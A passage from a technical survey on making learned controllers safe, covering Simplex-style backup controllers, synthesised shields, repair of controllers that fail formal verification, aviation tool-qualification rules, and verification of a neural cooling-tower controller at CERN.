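Engineers had combined a trusted controller with an untrusted one long before anyone shielded neural networks. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes Simplex, which lets a factory replace control software while the plant is running. Many factories avoided upgrades because a single bug could stop production. Majority voting among several computers didn't help, because computers with the new software were outvoted if they were a minority, and a bug could bring down the whole system if they were a majority.

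In Simplex, a safety controller monitors the new software and takes over if the plant leaves its normal operating states. Between the normal states and those in which damage occurs is a margin of states that are hazardous but cause no damage. Sha and colleagues demonstrated the design with an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to insert any bugs they liked into its control program, but the bugs could not make the control worse.

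Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They can run the fast one, check whether its output is in order, and use the slow one if the output is wrong or late. For a physical plant, it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct, but it is enough to check that a simple backup controller could still stabilise the plant afterwards. The Boeing 777 follows this principle. Its main flight controller is complex and new, and its backup uses 747 control laws that had been in service for over 25 years. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the backup can handle.

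A shield computed from a game allows every state from which some sequence of actions is safe. Simplex allows only states from which one particular backup controller is safe, so it has to intervene earlier. Suppose the backup in the car example brakes at only 4 m/s², although the brakes can achieve 5. It can prevent a collision only if the gap exceeds v²/8. At 12 m/s, it must therefore take over before the gap falls to 18 m, whereas the losing set begins at 14.4 m. In return, engineers only have to verify one simple controller instead of solving a game.

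### A program synthesised near a trained network

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, generate the backup controller automatically, using the trained network as a guide. Their plants have continuous states and actions, so there is no finite game to solve. For a pendulum with angle η and rotation speed ω, the method works as follows:

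1. Choose a simple form for the program, such as "apply the force θ₁η + θ₂ω".
2. Use a random search like the one in SMC-ES to find values of θ₁ and θ₂ that imitate the network. Unsafe states incur a heavy penalty.
3. Look for a barrier certificate, here a polynomial, that proves the program safe from every permitted start.
4. If there is none, shrink the set of starting states around one of them and try again. Once a proof succeeds, pick a start that it doesn't cover and find another program for that, until the proofs cover every start.

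The result is a short list of rules, each with a region in which it is proved safe. In one case, a single rule that applies the force −12.05η − 5.87ω was enough. During operation, the shield predicts the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state lies inside a proved region, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, it uses the action given by the rules.

The network also made the synthesis easier. Zhu and colleagues tried many times to train a safe linear program directly for a pendulum with a weak motor and always failed, but they quickly found one by imitating a trained network.

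The tests covered 15 systems in 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. The shield prevented every violation. In seven systems the network never failed and the shield never intervened. The table shows six of the other eight.

| System | State variables | Failures without shield | Interventions | Extra running time | Steps to settle, shielded network | Steps to settle, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
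| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 185 | 6.41% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.65% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 236 | 4.66% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Platoon of eight cars | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The shields rarely intervened. Even for the oscillator, the shield replaced fewer than 2% of the network's actions. The median increase in running time across all 15 systems was about 5%.

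The last two columns compare the shielded network with the synthesised program running on its own. The program took longer to settle in every system, and more than three times as long for the self-driving car. Zhu and colleagues didn't report settling times for the unshielded network, so the columns don't show how much the shield reduced performance. Where the shield never intervened, it only added computing time. For the oscillator, they acknowledge that the shield traded performance for safety.

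### Verified controllers used during training

Xiong and Jagannathan (2021), in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that backup controllers made to imitate the network often can't be verified if the network is also trained for goals other than safety. They instead generate backup controllers without a network, using a standard formula for linear controllers that hold a system near a target. They vary the formula's inputs at random to get a family of controllers. A search then tries different controllers in each block of 100 time steps until the reachable sets avoid all unsafe states. The resulting shield is active in both training and operation.

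For a simulated drone in changing wind, ordinary training produced 864,467 safety violations, while shielded training produced none. The shielded controllers earned more reward than ordinary ones on 19 of the 23 systems listed, and 24% to 40% less on the other four. Using the verified linear controllers alone would also have been safe, but they performed worse than the shielded networks on every system.

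This method also scaled to much larger systems. Zhu and colleagues' tool found no verified controller within an hour on 13 of 20 test systems, while Xiong and Jagannathan verified a system with 896 state variables in 49 minutes on average. However, their plants are linear, and the guarantee covers only 500 or 1,000 time steps. The 896-variable system consists of 32 slightly different copies of a 28-variable helicopter model, which is probably easier to verify than a single machine with 896 interacting variables. Xiong and Jagannathan trained neural controllers only for systems with up to 224 variables.

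### Running the shield only where the network may be unsafe

Zhu and colleagues' shield is fast because it evaluates only a few polynomials. Other shields take far longer to run than the network they protect. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250 controllers for Particle World, a simple task where an agent must reach a target without hitting obstacles. The five best had no collisions in 100 test runs, but a verifier found unsafe decisions in all five. A shield eliminated collisions and changed only 5% to 11% of the actions, but it made the runs 31 to 40 times slower.

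Their solution is to find out in advance where the shield is unnecessary:

1. A sampling program divides the network's input space into regions that look safe and regions that may be unsafe.
2. The verifier Marabou checks every region that looks safe. If it finds a bad decision, the region joins the possibly unsafe ones.
3. Another program merges the possibly unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000 in Particle World, into fewer and larger ones. These may include some safe inputs, for which the shield will run needlessly.
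4. During operation, the system runs the shield only if the current input lies in a possibly unsafe region.

The trained car controller, which brakes at 12 m, needs the filter only at closing speeds above 10 m/s and gaps between 12 and 15.6 m. At closing speeds up to 10 m/s, the filter would accept every action the controller proposes. At gaps above 15.6 m, the car can safely hold its speed for another tenth of a second even at 12 m/s, and at 12 m or less the controller is already braking.

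Corsi and colleagues also tested Mapless Navigation, in which a robot uses only its own sensors to find its way through an unknown arena. The table gives the ranges over five controllers for each task. Running times are relative to that of the network without a shield.

| Task | Running time, shield always on | Running time, guided by verification | Steps with the shield on | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
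| Particle World | 31.1–40.0× | 13.1–21.5× | 28.6–44.5% | 40.7–64.8% |
| Mapless Navigation | 4.4–4.8× | 1.5–3.6× | 1.3–61.7% | 20.5–71.1% |

In this design, verification reduces the work that the synthesised component does during operation. It doesn't speed up the synthesis, which took only 2.7 seconds for Particle World. Verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per controller on a computing cluster, but engineers need to run it only once.

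The verifier also doesn't have to succeed everywhere. If its check of a region is inconclusive, engineers can leave the shield on there, which takes some computing time. Without a shield, an inconclusive check would leave them unsure whether they could use the controller at all. The proposed hybrid design for ACAS Xu has the same advantage, but it falls back on the original table instead of a shield.

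Even with these savings, the Particle World controllers ran at least 13 times slower than without a shield, partly because Corsi and colleagues gave the shield 1,000 formulas to enforce. For Mapless Navigation, they skipped the check with Marabou to save time, so the guarantee there is only probabilistic.

### A safety controller built from proofs (ACAS X)

Jeannin and colleagues proposed using their proved safe regions to filter or re-score the advisories of ACAS X. Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues turned later proofs of this kind into a working safety controller in *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*. In 2016 they tested it alone and as an additional score within ACAS X.

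The controller has seven plans, each made up of one or two advisories. One plan is to descend at 1,500 ft/min or more and, a second later, to strengthen this to 2,500 ft/min. Every second, the controller uses formulas from the proofs to decide what to do:

- If some plan would still be safe after another second of any flight the model allows, it doesn't intervene.
- If a plan is safe only when it starts now, the controller selects that plan, unless ACAS X is already following a safe one.
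- If no plan is certain to be safe, it selects the one with the largest guaranteed vertical separation.

Kouskoulas and colleagues first designed simulated encounters around states where ACAS X gave dangerous advice even though safe advice was available. When the sensors behaved as the proofs assumed, the safety controller prevented every near collision.

They then added the actual noise from ACAS X's tracking module. In one encounter, the estimated horizontal distance jumped from about 50 ft to 800 ft within seconds, which made the situation look much safer than it was. ACAS X alone had near collisions in about 90% of these encounters. With the added score, the rate fell to about 45%, and it was lower still with the safety controller alone. Reversed advisories, a concern with such overrides, did not become a bigger problem. The developers made the tracking more stable in later versions.

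In 500,000 simulated encounters that were more typical of US airspace, the probability of a near collision fell from 1.69 to 1.63 in 10,000. Given the reported standard deviations, this difference could be due to chance. Kouskoulas and colleagues explain that the dangerous states they targeted rarely occur in this sample. They didn't report how the safety controller performs on its own in these encounters, so the results don't show that it could replace ACAS X.

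### When the plant differs from the model

A shield's guarantee holds only if the model is right. This is the main objection to shields, and the noisy encounters illustrate it. Alshiekh and colleagues build this condition into the game. If the plant does something the abstraction rules out, the game counts as won, and the shield's guarantee no longer applies from then on. They reply that some model is unavoidable, because without one there is no way to know which actions are unsafe.

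A shield can still be useful in conditions outside its model. The controller built by Kouskoulas and colleagues, for example, still helped by choosing the plan with the most separation. Engineers can also include disturbances in the model from the start, but the shield will then intervene earlier.

When the plant changes, engineers can generate a new shield and keep the network, but only if they notice the change and describe it correctly. Zhu and colleagues tried this with a longer cart-pole, a heavier pendulum, a longer pendulum, and a road with a new obstacle. Each new shield took between four and ten minutes to generate, whereas training one of the networks took at least 25 minutes. On the road with the obstacle, the network alone failed 203 times in 1,000 runs, and the shield had to intervene 108,320 times.

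*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) bases shields on proofs that contain parameters instead of fixed numbers. For the car, such a proof would show that, for any braking rate b, the gap must exceed v²/(2b). The shield could assume b = 4 m/s² at first and switch to 5 m/s² once measurements showed that the road was dry.

### Unnecessary interventions and unfamiliar states

A shield may also intervene when there is no danger. Zhu and colleagues found that 26% of the interventions for the oscillator were unnecessary. More flexible certificates can reduce the number of interventions, but they sometimes add overhead or take too long to find. When the degree of the polynomials was raised from 4 to 8, interventions for the pendulum fell by 24% and the overhead barely changed. For the self-driving car, interventions fell by only 4%, while the overhead rose from 7% to 27%. For the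 platoon of eight cars, the search for a degree-8 certificate timed out after two hours.

The platoon's network failed in 40 runs, but the shield intervened 1,080 times, and every intervention was necessary. After each correction, the network usually proposed another unsafe action, so the shield had to correct it repeatedly before the cars returned to a state the network could handle. Training without a shield may cover few of the states that a shield's corrections lead to. The shield still keeps the system safe, because its guarantee holds for any action the network proposes, but the system may make little progress.

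Training with the shield should help, and recent experiments support this, though only on small systems. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trains controllers that also decide how long to wait before the next control update, since longer waits reduce communication. Without the shield, the average wait fell from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds on cart-pole and from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds on a quadrotor, and both systems strayed further from their targets.

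*FAITH* (2026) addresses high-dimensional systems by learning both the controller and the safety filter. When training ignored the filter's corrections, the controller did not adapt to them and earned less reward. Safety also fell slightly, perhaps because the controller proposed more unsafe actions. An already trained filter also worked with a newly trained controller, with measured safety rates of 99.98% and 100% in two environments. These rates come from test runs, and a learned filter doesn't carry the guarantee of a shield computed from a game or a proof.

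## Repairing a trained cruise controller that fails verification

A shield corrects a controller's faults during operation but doesn't remove them. Engineers who find a fault before deployment can also remove it from the controller. They can train a new controller, but it may fail verification too. They can retrain the old one on its failures, but this tends to change its behaviour everywhere and may introduce new faults. Or they can change only the decisions that lead to a violation, as the patch in the first section did by making the car brake earlier.

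Kresse and colleagues automate this local change in a procedure called ReachECO. ECO stands for engineering change order, a term from circuit design for a small modification to a finished circuit that keeps as much of the original as possible.

### Finding the decision to change

The trained car controller from the first section brakes fully once the gap is 12 m or less. Suppose it decides every tenth of a second and starts at a closing speed of 12 m/s and a gap of 20 m. It begins to brake at 11.6 m and hits the lead car 1.3 seconds later. The controller could last have prevented the crash by braking at a gap of 15.2 m, 16 decisions before the final one, but it held its speed.

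Suppose ReachECO receives only the specification that the gap must stay positive, and may replace an action only with full braking. It works backwards from the last decision before the impact, skipping decisions where the car is already braking because it can't improve them. At 12.8 m the controller was still holding its speed, so ReachECO makes it brake there. This keeps the car safe for as many steps as the search looked ahead, but delays the crash by less than two tenths of a second. The analysis then finds the new crash, and the next repair moves the braking point to 14 m, which is still too late. A further repair moves it to 15.2 m, which is early enough.

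If ReachECO has the losing set from the start, a single repair is enough. When the gap is 15.2 m, holding the speed leads to a gap of 14 m, which is in the losing set, so the analysis flags that decision immediately.

Without this information, ReachECO can build part of the losing set as it runs, working backwards from the collisions as synthesis does. Later searches can then reject any action that leads into that part, without following the car to the collision.

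### From a failed check to a patch

ReachECO works on controllers that take one fixed action in each of finitely many cells, and it follows boxes of states rather than single runs:

1. Compute the reachable boxes forwards, one decision at a time. A box fails if the controller's action might lead to an unsafe state before the next decision, or into the known part of the losing set.
2. For each failing box, look for a safe action, then for a safe action in every box that could follow, and so on for the required number of steps.
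3. If there is none, go back to the box that led to this one and search again, looking one step further ahead.
4. Once every failure has a safe continuation, choose one action per cell so that the requirements from all failures, old and new, hold together.
5. Resume the forward analysis from the earliest step that the changes affect. Stop at a fixed number of steps, or earlier if the boxes at some step fit inside those of the step before.

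The search in the second step looks for an action that leaves a suitable next action in every box that may follow, and so on for the steps after that. This has the same form as the games that synthesis algorithms solve for robots. A failed check therefore leads to a small synthesis problem, limited to the area around the failure and a certain number of steps.

The fourth step is necessary because separate solutions can conflict. Suppose a car is heading for an obstacle and two failing boxes lie in the same cell. One box requires steering left and the other requires steering right, but the cell can have only one action. ReachECO keeps all the safe continuations it finds and passes them to a constraint solver, which searches for a compatible choice close to the original controller. If there is none, ReachECO goes back further in time, where an earlier change may avoid the conflict.

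Kresse and colleagues tested this on Differentiable Weightless Controllers, which learn by gradient descent like a neural network but run as circuits made of small lookup tables. The patch is an extra circuit that recognises the repaired cells and adds a stored correction to the controller's output. Everywhere else it adds zero, so the original behaviour is unchanged there. Unlike a shield, the patch doesn't have to predict the next state during operation.

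### What the procedure guarantees

Every controller that ReachECO returns is safe in the model for the number of steps checked, or for ever if the boxes stopped growing. This soundness theorem assumes that the computed boxes contain every state the plant could reach.

A second theorem guarantees that ReachECO terminates, though it may return "unknown". Each requirement derived from a failure rules out the controller that failed, and finitely many cells and actions allow only finitely many controllers. The theorem also assumes a limit on the number of steps and a solver that finds a compatible choice whenever one exists.

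The completeness theorem guarantees that ReachECO returns a certified controller if two conditions hold. First, some controller with the same cells must pass the box-by-box test from every permitted start, including the test against ReachECO's final losing set. Second, the search must try this controller's action in every box where it matters. The controller that ReachECO returns may differ from this one. A search that tries every action always meets the second condition, but Kresse and colleagues call such a search "largely aspirational" because there may be too many actions. The theorem does not cover safe controllers that would need smaller cells, or tighter boxes to prove them safe.

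### Results for cruise control

Kresse and colleagues trained five cruise controllers to follow a lead car at constant speed. Their car can brake at 100 m/s², about ten times the acceleration of gravity, so the results don't describe a real car. Before repair, the controllers collided in 12% to 33% of test runs. ReachECO repaired all five and proved them safe for an unlimited time.

The mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. The reward is higher for gentle acceleration, but each collision subtracts 2,000, so removing the collisions was bound to raise it. The increase doesn't show how much reward a controller that rarely crashes would lose if it were repaired.

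Knowing more about the losing set made repair much faster. For starting gaps of up to 30 m, ReachECO took 163 seconds on average when it used only collisions as the losing set. The average fell to 29 seconds when it built up a larger losing set during the search, 11 seconds when it started from a partial set, and 3 seconds when it started from the exact set.

For gaps of up to 100 m, Kresse and colleagues compared ReachECO with four alternatives. Two of them fine-tune the controller repeatedly until it passes verification. They train it to brake fully in the cases where the verifier finds a failure, and also train it on 100,000 safe decisions by the original controller to preserve its behaviour. One uses the verifier BBReach, which computes reachable boxes, and the other uses NCubeV, which checks networks against a proved braking rule. The third, REASSURE, comes from *Sound and Complete Neural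 Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) and adds small patch networks that change the output only around the faulty inputs. The fourth, STLGym, continues reinforcement learning with a reward based on the smallest gap so far.

| Method | Losing set given | Controller | Certified | Time | States changed | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | Lookup tables | Yes | 2 s | 8.2% | 0.036 |
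| Fine-tuning with BBReach | Yes | Lookup tables | Yes | 25 s | 96.9% | 0.324 |
| Fine-tuning with NCubeV | Yes | ReLU network | Yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% | 0.036 |
| REASSURE | Yes | ReLU network | Verifier not applicable | 88 s, repair only | 1.2% | 0.003 |
| ReachECO | No | Lookup tables | Yes | 19 s | 12.6% | 0.057 |
| STLGym | No | ReLU network | No | 47 s, repair only | 41.4% | 0.151 |

A state counts as changed if the controller's output there differs from the original by more than a millionth. The percentage therefore shows how widespread the changes are, but not how large. The last column gives their average size over all states, on a scale where full braking is 1.

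The comparison with BBReach is the fairest because both methods repaired the same type of controller. Fine-tuning changed almost every state, and the average change was nine times as large as ReachECO's. The comparison with NCubeV is less clear. ReachECO was far faster and changed fewer states, but the average change was the same for both methods. The ReLU network was also safer before repair, colliding in 12.7% of test runs, compared with an average of 24.6% for the five other controllers.

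REASSURE changed the least, which Kresse and colleagues attribute at least partly to this safer starting point. They couldn't certify the result, because NCubeV doesn't support networks with such patches.

Even without the losing set, ReachECO could replace an action only with full braking, so its designers had already specified how to avoid a collision. Trying eleven actions was feasible for gaps of up to 30 m but not for 100 m, where the search had to look at least eleven steps ahead. STLGym had a more basic problem than loose bounds, because its controllers still caused collisions in simulation at every stage of retraining that Kresse and colleagues tested.

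### A docking spacecraft and a steered car

In Docking2D, a spacecraft must approach a docking point while obeying a speed limit that becomes stricter as the spacecraft gets closer. No entrant in a 2025 verification competition could certify a controller for the whole starting region. Kresse and colleagues certified all three of their controllers on a larger region, in 15 minutes to just over an hour each.

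One controller passed without repair, even though 4.4% of its test runs from outside the certified region had been unsafe. Another had shown no failures in testing but needed changes in five cells. The third had failed in 24% of test runs from the certified region, and ReachECO changed 3,309 of its cells, less than 0.001% of the total. Because these changes were thousands of separate exceptions, the patch still needed about 6,400 hardware lookup tables, nearly as many as the original controller.

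The forward analysis kept this patch from becoming much larger. A simpler patch would correct every cell from which an unsafe state might follow, including cells the spacecraft never reaches. Kresse and colleagues estimated that it would need at least 120,000 lookup tables for the same controller.

Car2D, the simulated car, had failed its check despite 1,000 test runs without a violation. ReachECO took 42 seconds to produce a controller that passed, changing the steering in 39 of 40,000 cells. Most searches went only one step ahead, and the longest went three.

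The test runs almost never reached some of the changed cells. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the failures there are real or come from the size of the boxes. 1,000 runs can easily miss real failures. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) found a cart-pole controller that failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. If the Car2D failures are not real, ReachECO has replaced a safe controller with a slightly different one that is easier to prove safe. Training a controller together with its certificate can have the same effect.

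### Repair by retraining

*Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (2021) describes an earlier method that computes where a controller violates its specification, then trains the controller further on runs that start from unsafe states. One of its tests was a simulated rocket that had to land upright. The analysis covers only one step at a time, so it can't trace a violation back to an earlier mistake.

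König and colleagues do trace violations back when they retrain decision trees, which also take one action in each box-shaped region. When a reachable box becomes unsafe, their method, VESPA, follows it back through the preceding decisions (ten steps for cart-pole) and starts half of the new training runs from there. Starting from the violation itself would be useless because the controller could no longer recover.

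VESPA was tested on a car that has to rock back and forth to escape from a valley within 200 steps. None of the original controllers could do this from every permitted start. In 53 of 60 attempts, retraining with counterexamples produced a controller that was proven to do so. Retraining from ordinary starting states, with the same repeated checks, succeeded in 46 of 60. The counterexamples therefore helped, but most of the success came from further training and repeated checks.

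On cart-pole, König and colleagues could not certify any controller for the full 200 steps, because the verifier ran out of memory. Their repair raised the average number of steps proved safe from 64 to at least 93, compared with at least 85 after ordinary retraining. The average reward fell from 496 to 423 out of 500, probably because the retraining runs ended after 200 steps while the reward is measured over 500.

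Retraining for several safety properties may also cycle, because each round can achieve one property by undoing another, as *Safe-by-Repair* (2021) warns. Keeping all earlier counterexamples reduces this risk, but the process still might not end. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, study a loop that finds the best parameters satisfying the specification on all counterexamples so far, uses a verifier to search for another, and repeats.

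One of their examples can be adapted to braking. Suppose a controller brakes at a gap of θ metres, and cars from the permitted starts need up to 10 m to stop. Each repair picks the smallest θ that is enough for all the counterexamples so far. If the verifier always returns the worst counterexample, it reports a car that needs 10 m, and one repair is enough. A verifier that may return any counterexample could report cars that need 1.67 m, 2.5 m, 3 m, 3.33 m and so on, approaching 5 m. The loop would then never end, although θ = 10 solves the problem.

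Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop ends for linear models and single ReLU units if the verifier returns the worst counterexample, because that counterexample is always at one of the input region's finitely many corners. For whole networks, the loop can run forever if the inputs are unbounded, and nobody knows whether it always ends if they are bounded. In their experiments with ACAS Xu networks and an image classifier, however, stopping at the first counterexample usually repaired the network faster than searching for the worst. ReachECO can't run forever in this way, because it chooses among finitely many controllers instead of adjusting weights that can vary continuously.

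Another way to avoid an endless loop is to calculate the repair directly. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses a network's original weights to determine which ReLU units are on and a new set of weights to determine the output. A linear program can then find a change to the new weights that repairs the network on a finite list of inputs. The method can also repair whole regions of inputs, but Boetius and colleagues describe it as limited to two-dimensional input spaces.

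Such methods need to know the correct output for each faulty input. For the car, someone would first have to work out that the controller must brake at 15.2 m. ReachECO obtains this information from the failed check.

### The difficulty of finding the smallest repair

Engineers would ideally make the fewest changes that remove the fault. Gaillard, Patrizi and Perelli (2024), in *Strategy Repair in Reachability Games*, study this problem for games with finitely many states, in which a controller has to reach a target whatever its opponent does. Finding a winning strategy takes time polynomial in the size of the game, but deciding whether at most k changes can make a given strategy winning is NP-complete. Staying close to the old controller can therefore make the problem harder than computing a new one.

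Gaillard and colleagues' proof uses the vertex cover problem, which is to find the fewest points in a network that together touch every connection. They turn each connection into a loop in which the old strategy can get stuck. Changing the strategy at one point breaks every loop that passes through it, so the smallest repair corresponds to the smallest vertex cover.

Only the exact minimum is hard to find. Gaillard and colleagues also give a fast algorithm that always produces a winning strategy and stayed close to the minimum in their experiments. At each step, it makes the change that lets the strategy win from the most additional states. Calamoneri, Gaillard and colleagues make such algorithms faster in *Strategy Repair in Reachability Games via a Graph Quotientation* by merging states that a single change would repair together. ReachECO also approximates the minimum. Its solver searches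 for the smallest change for at most 60 seconds, then uses the best solution it has found.

The number of state variables is a more serious limit. The cruise control model has two, and the spacecraft and steered car models have four each. More variables mean more boxes to follow, and a failure that takes many steps to develop requires a longer search. ReachECO also needs a controller with finitely many cells. The decision trees used by König and colleagues meet this requirement, so ReachECO could probably repair them too. An ordinary ReLU network meets it only if engineers round the network's inputs, as Bak and Tran did for ACAS Xu.

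## Safety standards and the trust placed in generators and checkers

ReachECO may contain bugs, like every synthesis tool and verifier in the earlier sections. A bug in a synthesis tool can put a dangerous action into the controller, while a bug in a verifier can't change the controller but can let a dangerous one pass. Aviation rules reflect this difference in how much evidence they require before engineers may rely on a tool.

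### How aviation rules grade a tool

DO-178C is the main standard for airborne software, and its companion, DO-330, covers the tools that engineers use to write and check that software. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts both as one way, though not the only one, to comply with the regulations. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) counterpart, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, matches the American text as far as practicable.

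An aircraft's safety assessment assigns each piece of software a level. Level A means that a failure could be catastrophic, and levels B to D cover less severe consequences. A tool needs qualification if it replaces or shortens a step that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output. Qualification means documented evidence that the tool is reliable enough for its job. LDRA, a maker of test tools, states in its briefing *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* that the tool must give at least as much confidence as the step it replaces.

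How strictly a tool must be qualified depends on the software level and on what the tool could do wrong. Rapita Systems, another toolmaker, summarises the three criteria, and the FAA circular gives the tool qualification level (TQL) for each, with TQL-1 being the strictest.

| Criterion | Software level A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The tool's output is part of the airborne software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
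| 2. The tool could miss an error, and engineers use its result to drop or reduce other steps | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3. The tool could only miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A synthesis tool that generates a controller for level A software meets criterion 1 and needs TQL-1. If nobody verifies the synthesis tool's output, DO-330 requires the same level for any tool that could introduce an error into it, such as a compiler or constraint solver.

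A verifier falls under criterion 3 if engineers use its proof only for the check that it automates. If they also use the proof to justify running fewer tests, criterion 2 applies, because an error the verifier missed would have fewer chances to be caught. The previous edition of the standard, DO-178B, put all verification tools in one class. The FAA tells developers to requalify a tool qualified under DO-178B if its use now calls for TQL-4.

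A training pipeline also seems to meet criterion 1, since the weights it produces end up in the aircraft. But qualifying it would achieve much less than it would for a synthesis tool. A synthesis tool that works as intended returns only controllers that meet the specification in the model, whereas a training program can work as intended and still return an unsafe controller, because its task is to raise a score. The evidence for safety therefore has to come from examining the trained controller.

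### Checking each output instead of the tool

Because the rule applies only to unverified output, engineers can leave the generator unqualified if they verify everything it produces. EASA (2026) likewise says, in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, that AI tools may need no qualification if engineers verify their outputs fully and independently. If engineers rely on an output in a safety-related activity without such a check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk.

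Fully verifying a car's controller requires more than proving that the car never hits the vehicle ahead. That proof doesn't cover the controller's running time, its memory use or its behaviour when a sensor fails, so engineers would still have to verify these separately.

The check is much easier if the generator also supplies evidence. For the cruise controller on a grid of speeds and gaps, the evidence could be a proposed invariant S, a set of states that should contain every permitted start and no collision, and that the car should never leave. With 100 speeds and 1,000 gaps, a small program can test S in one pass through at most 100,000 states, whereas computing the losing set takes repeated passes. The test doesn't depend on how the generator found S. If a bug put a losing state into S, some run from that state would end in a collision, so the test would fail somewhere along that run.

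Network verifiers can supply evidence too. For the two-unit network from the section on ACAS Xu, the proof would consist of the two cases and a line of arithmetic for each. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every input and that the arithmetic is right. The verifier may have used elaborate heuristics to choose the cases, but a mistake in those heuristics could at worst produce a proof that the checker rejects. For a large network, the list of cases can be very long.

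KeYmaera X, the successor to the program Jeannin and colleagues used to prove their theorem about ACAS X, separates searching for a proof from checking it in the same way. Its search procedures may try any proof step, but only a core of fewer than 2,000 lines of code can accept one.

With this arrangement, the checker has to be qualified instead of the generator. For level A software, the requirement drops from TQL-1 for a large synthesis tool to TQL-4 or TQL-5 for a small program. But the generator has to find a proof for every controller it delivers, and the work on certificates showed that it may fail to find one even for a safe controller.

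### What a shared specification hides

If a synthesis tool and a proof checker both work correctly and use the same plant model and specification, the check always succeeds, even if the model describes the plant poorly. A check can reveal an error in the model or specification only if it uses something the generator did not use.

For example, suppose a car's brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, but the models used by the synthesis tool and the verifier both omit this delay. At a closing speed of 12 m/s, the synthesised controller from the first section brakes at a gap of 15.2 m. The verifier calculates a stopping distance of 14.4 m and certifies the controller with 0.8 m to spare. The real car covers 3.6 m before the brakes act, which leaves 11.6 m, and it hits the lead car at 5.3 m/s. Rerunning the verifier, or using a better one with the same model, would not reveal the collision, but a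 verifier whose model came from brake tests would find it.

The model used to check a controller needs to differ from the model used to generate it only where the latter is wrong. In the work on ACAS X, von Essen and Giannakopoulou reused the optimisation's assumptions and so couldn't test them. Jeannin and colleagues used a separate flight model, which helped to expose a faulty time estimate. Similarly, checking a controller against the formula that produced it can't reveal a requirement missing from that formula. The robot that blocked its neighbour forever would have passed any such check.

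Having two teams write the specification makes their models more likely to differ but doesn't guarantee it. If both teams rely on the same data sheet and it leaves out the brake delay, both models will leave it out.

None of this makes a check against a shared specification useless. Such a check can still find errors of computation and training:

| Error | Check with the same model and specification | Check with separately written ones |
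|---|---|---|
| Bug in the synthesis tool | Can find it | Can find it |
| Unsafe decision left by training | Can find it | Can find it |
| Brake delay missing from the model | Misses it | Finds it if the second model includes the delay |
| Requirement missing from the specification | Misses it | Finds it if the second author thought of it |

Checking a controller is more useful when it was trained than when it was synthesised exactly. Violations are common in trained controllers, as the checks of collision avoidance networks showed. An exactly synthesised controller can violate its specification in the model only because of a software bug, so the check should rarely find a violation.

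In the train-then-verify approach, the formal specification also adds information, because training used only a reward. If the reward penalises collisions too lightly, verification can expose the resulting unsafe behaviour. But training and verification often share a plant model. A controller that learned to brake in a simulator with instant brakes will pass a check that uses the simulator's equations, then fail on the road as the synthesised controller did.

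### A neural controller for cooling towers at CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has tried verification on a neural controller for the cooling towers that supply its Large Hadron Collider with chilled water. The controller chooses between spraying the hot water with the fan on (ventilation), spraying it with the fan off (showering), and sending it through a bypass. In ventilation mode, it also sets the fan speed. The aim is to keep the water temperature within strict limits while using as little energy as possible.

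Model predictive control can do this by using a model of the plant to plan ahead, computing a new plan at every step. But it may need more memory and computing power than a programmable logic controller (PLC) has, and most industrial plants run on these rugged computers. Engineers therefore trained a network to imitate the planner, much as others had trained networks to imitate the ACAS Xu table. The preliminary version has three temperature inputs and four hidden layers of eight units each.

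In *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code* (2023), Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues examined six properties of this network with three programs. PLCverif, developed at CERN, translates PLC code for a model checker. Z3 is a general-purpose solver, and nnenum is a specialised network verifier.

| Property | PLCverif | Z3 | nnenum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each mode can occur | 82 min | 8 min | < 1 s | Inputs found |
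| Each range of fan speeds can occur | 103 min | 29 min | < 1 s | Inputs found |
| In ventilation mode, fan speed is 60–100% | 41 min | 17 min | – | Violated |
| Ventilation continues if all temperatures rise | 2 min | 12 min | < 1 s | Violated |
| No numerical overflow in the mode scores | 11 s | – | – | Holds |
| A small change in the inputs doesn't change the mode | 59 min | 47 min | – | Violated |

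The times for the first two properties are averages over several queries. For both, finding an input was the desired result, since a mode that could never occur would suggest a design error. The violation in the last row was also expected, because any controller that uses more than one mode has to switch somewhere, and engineers can see where from the counterexamples. The other two violations are more serious. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues replayed a counterexample for the fan speed in a simulator of the PLC and confirmed that the network behaves this way.

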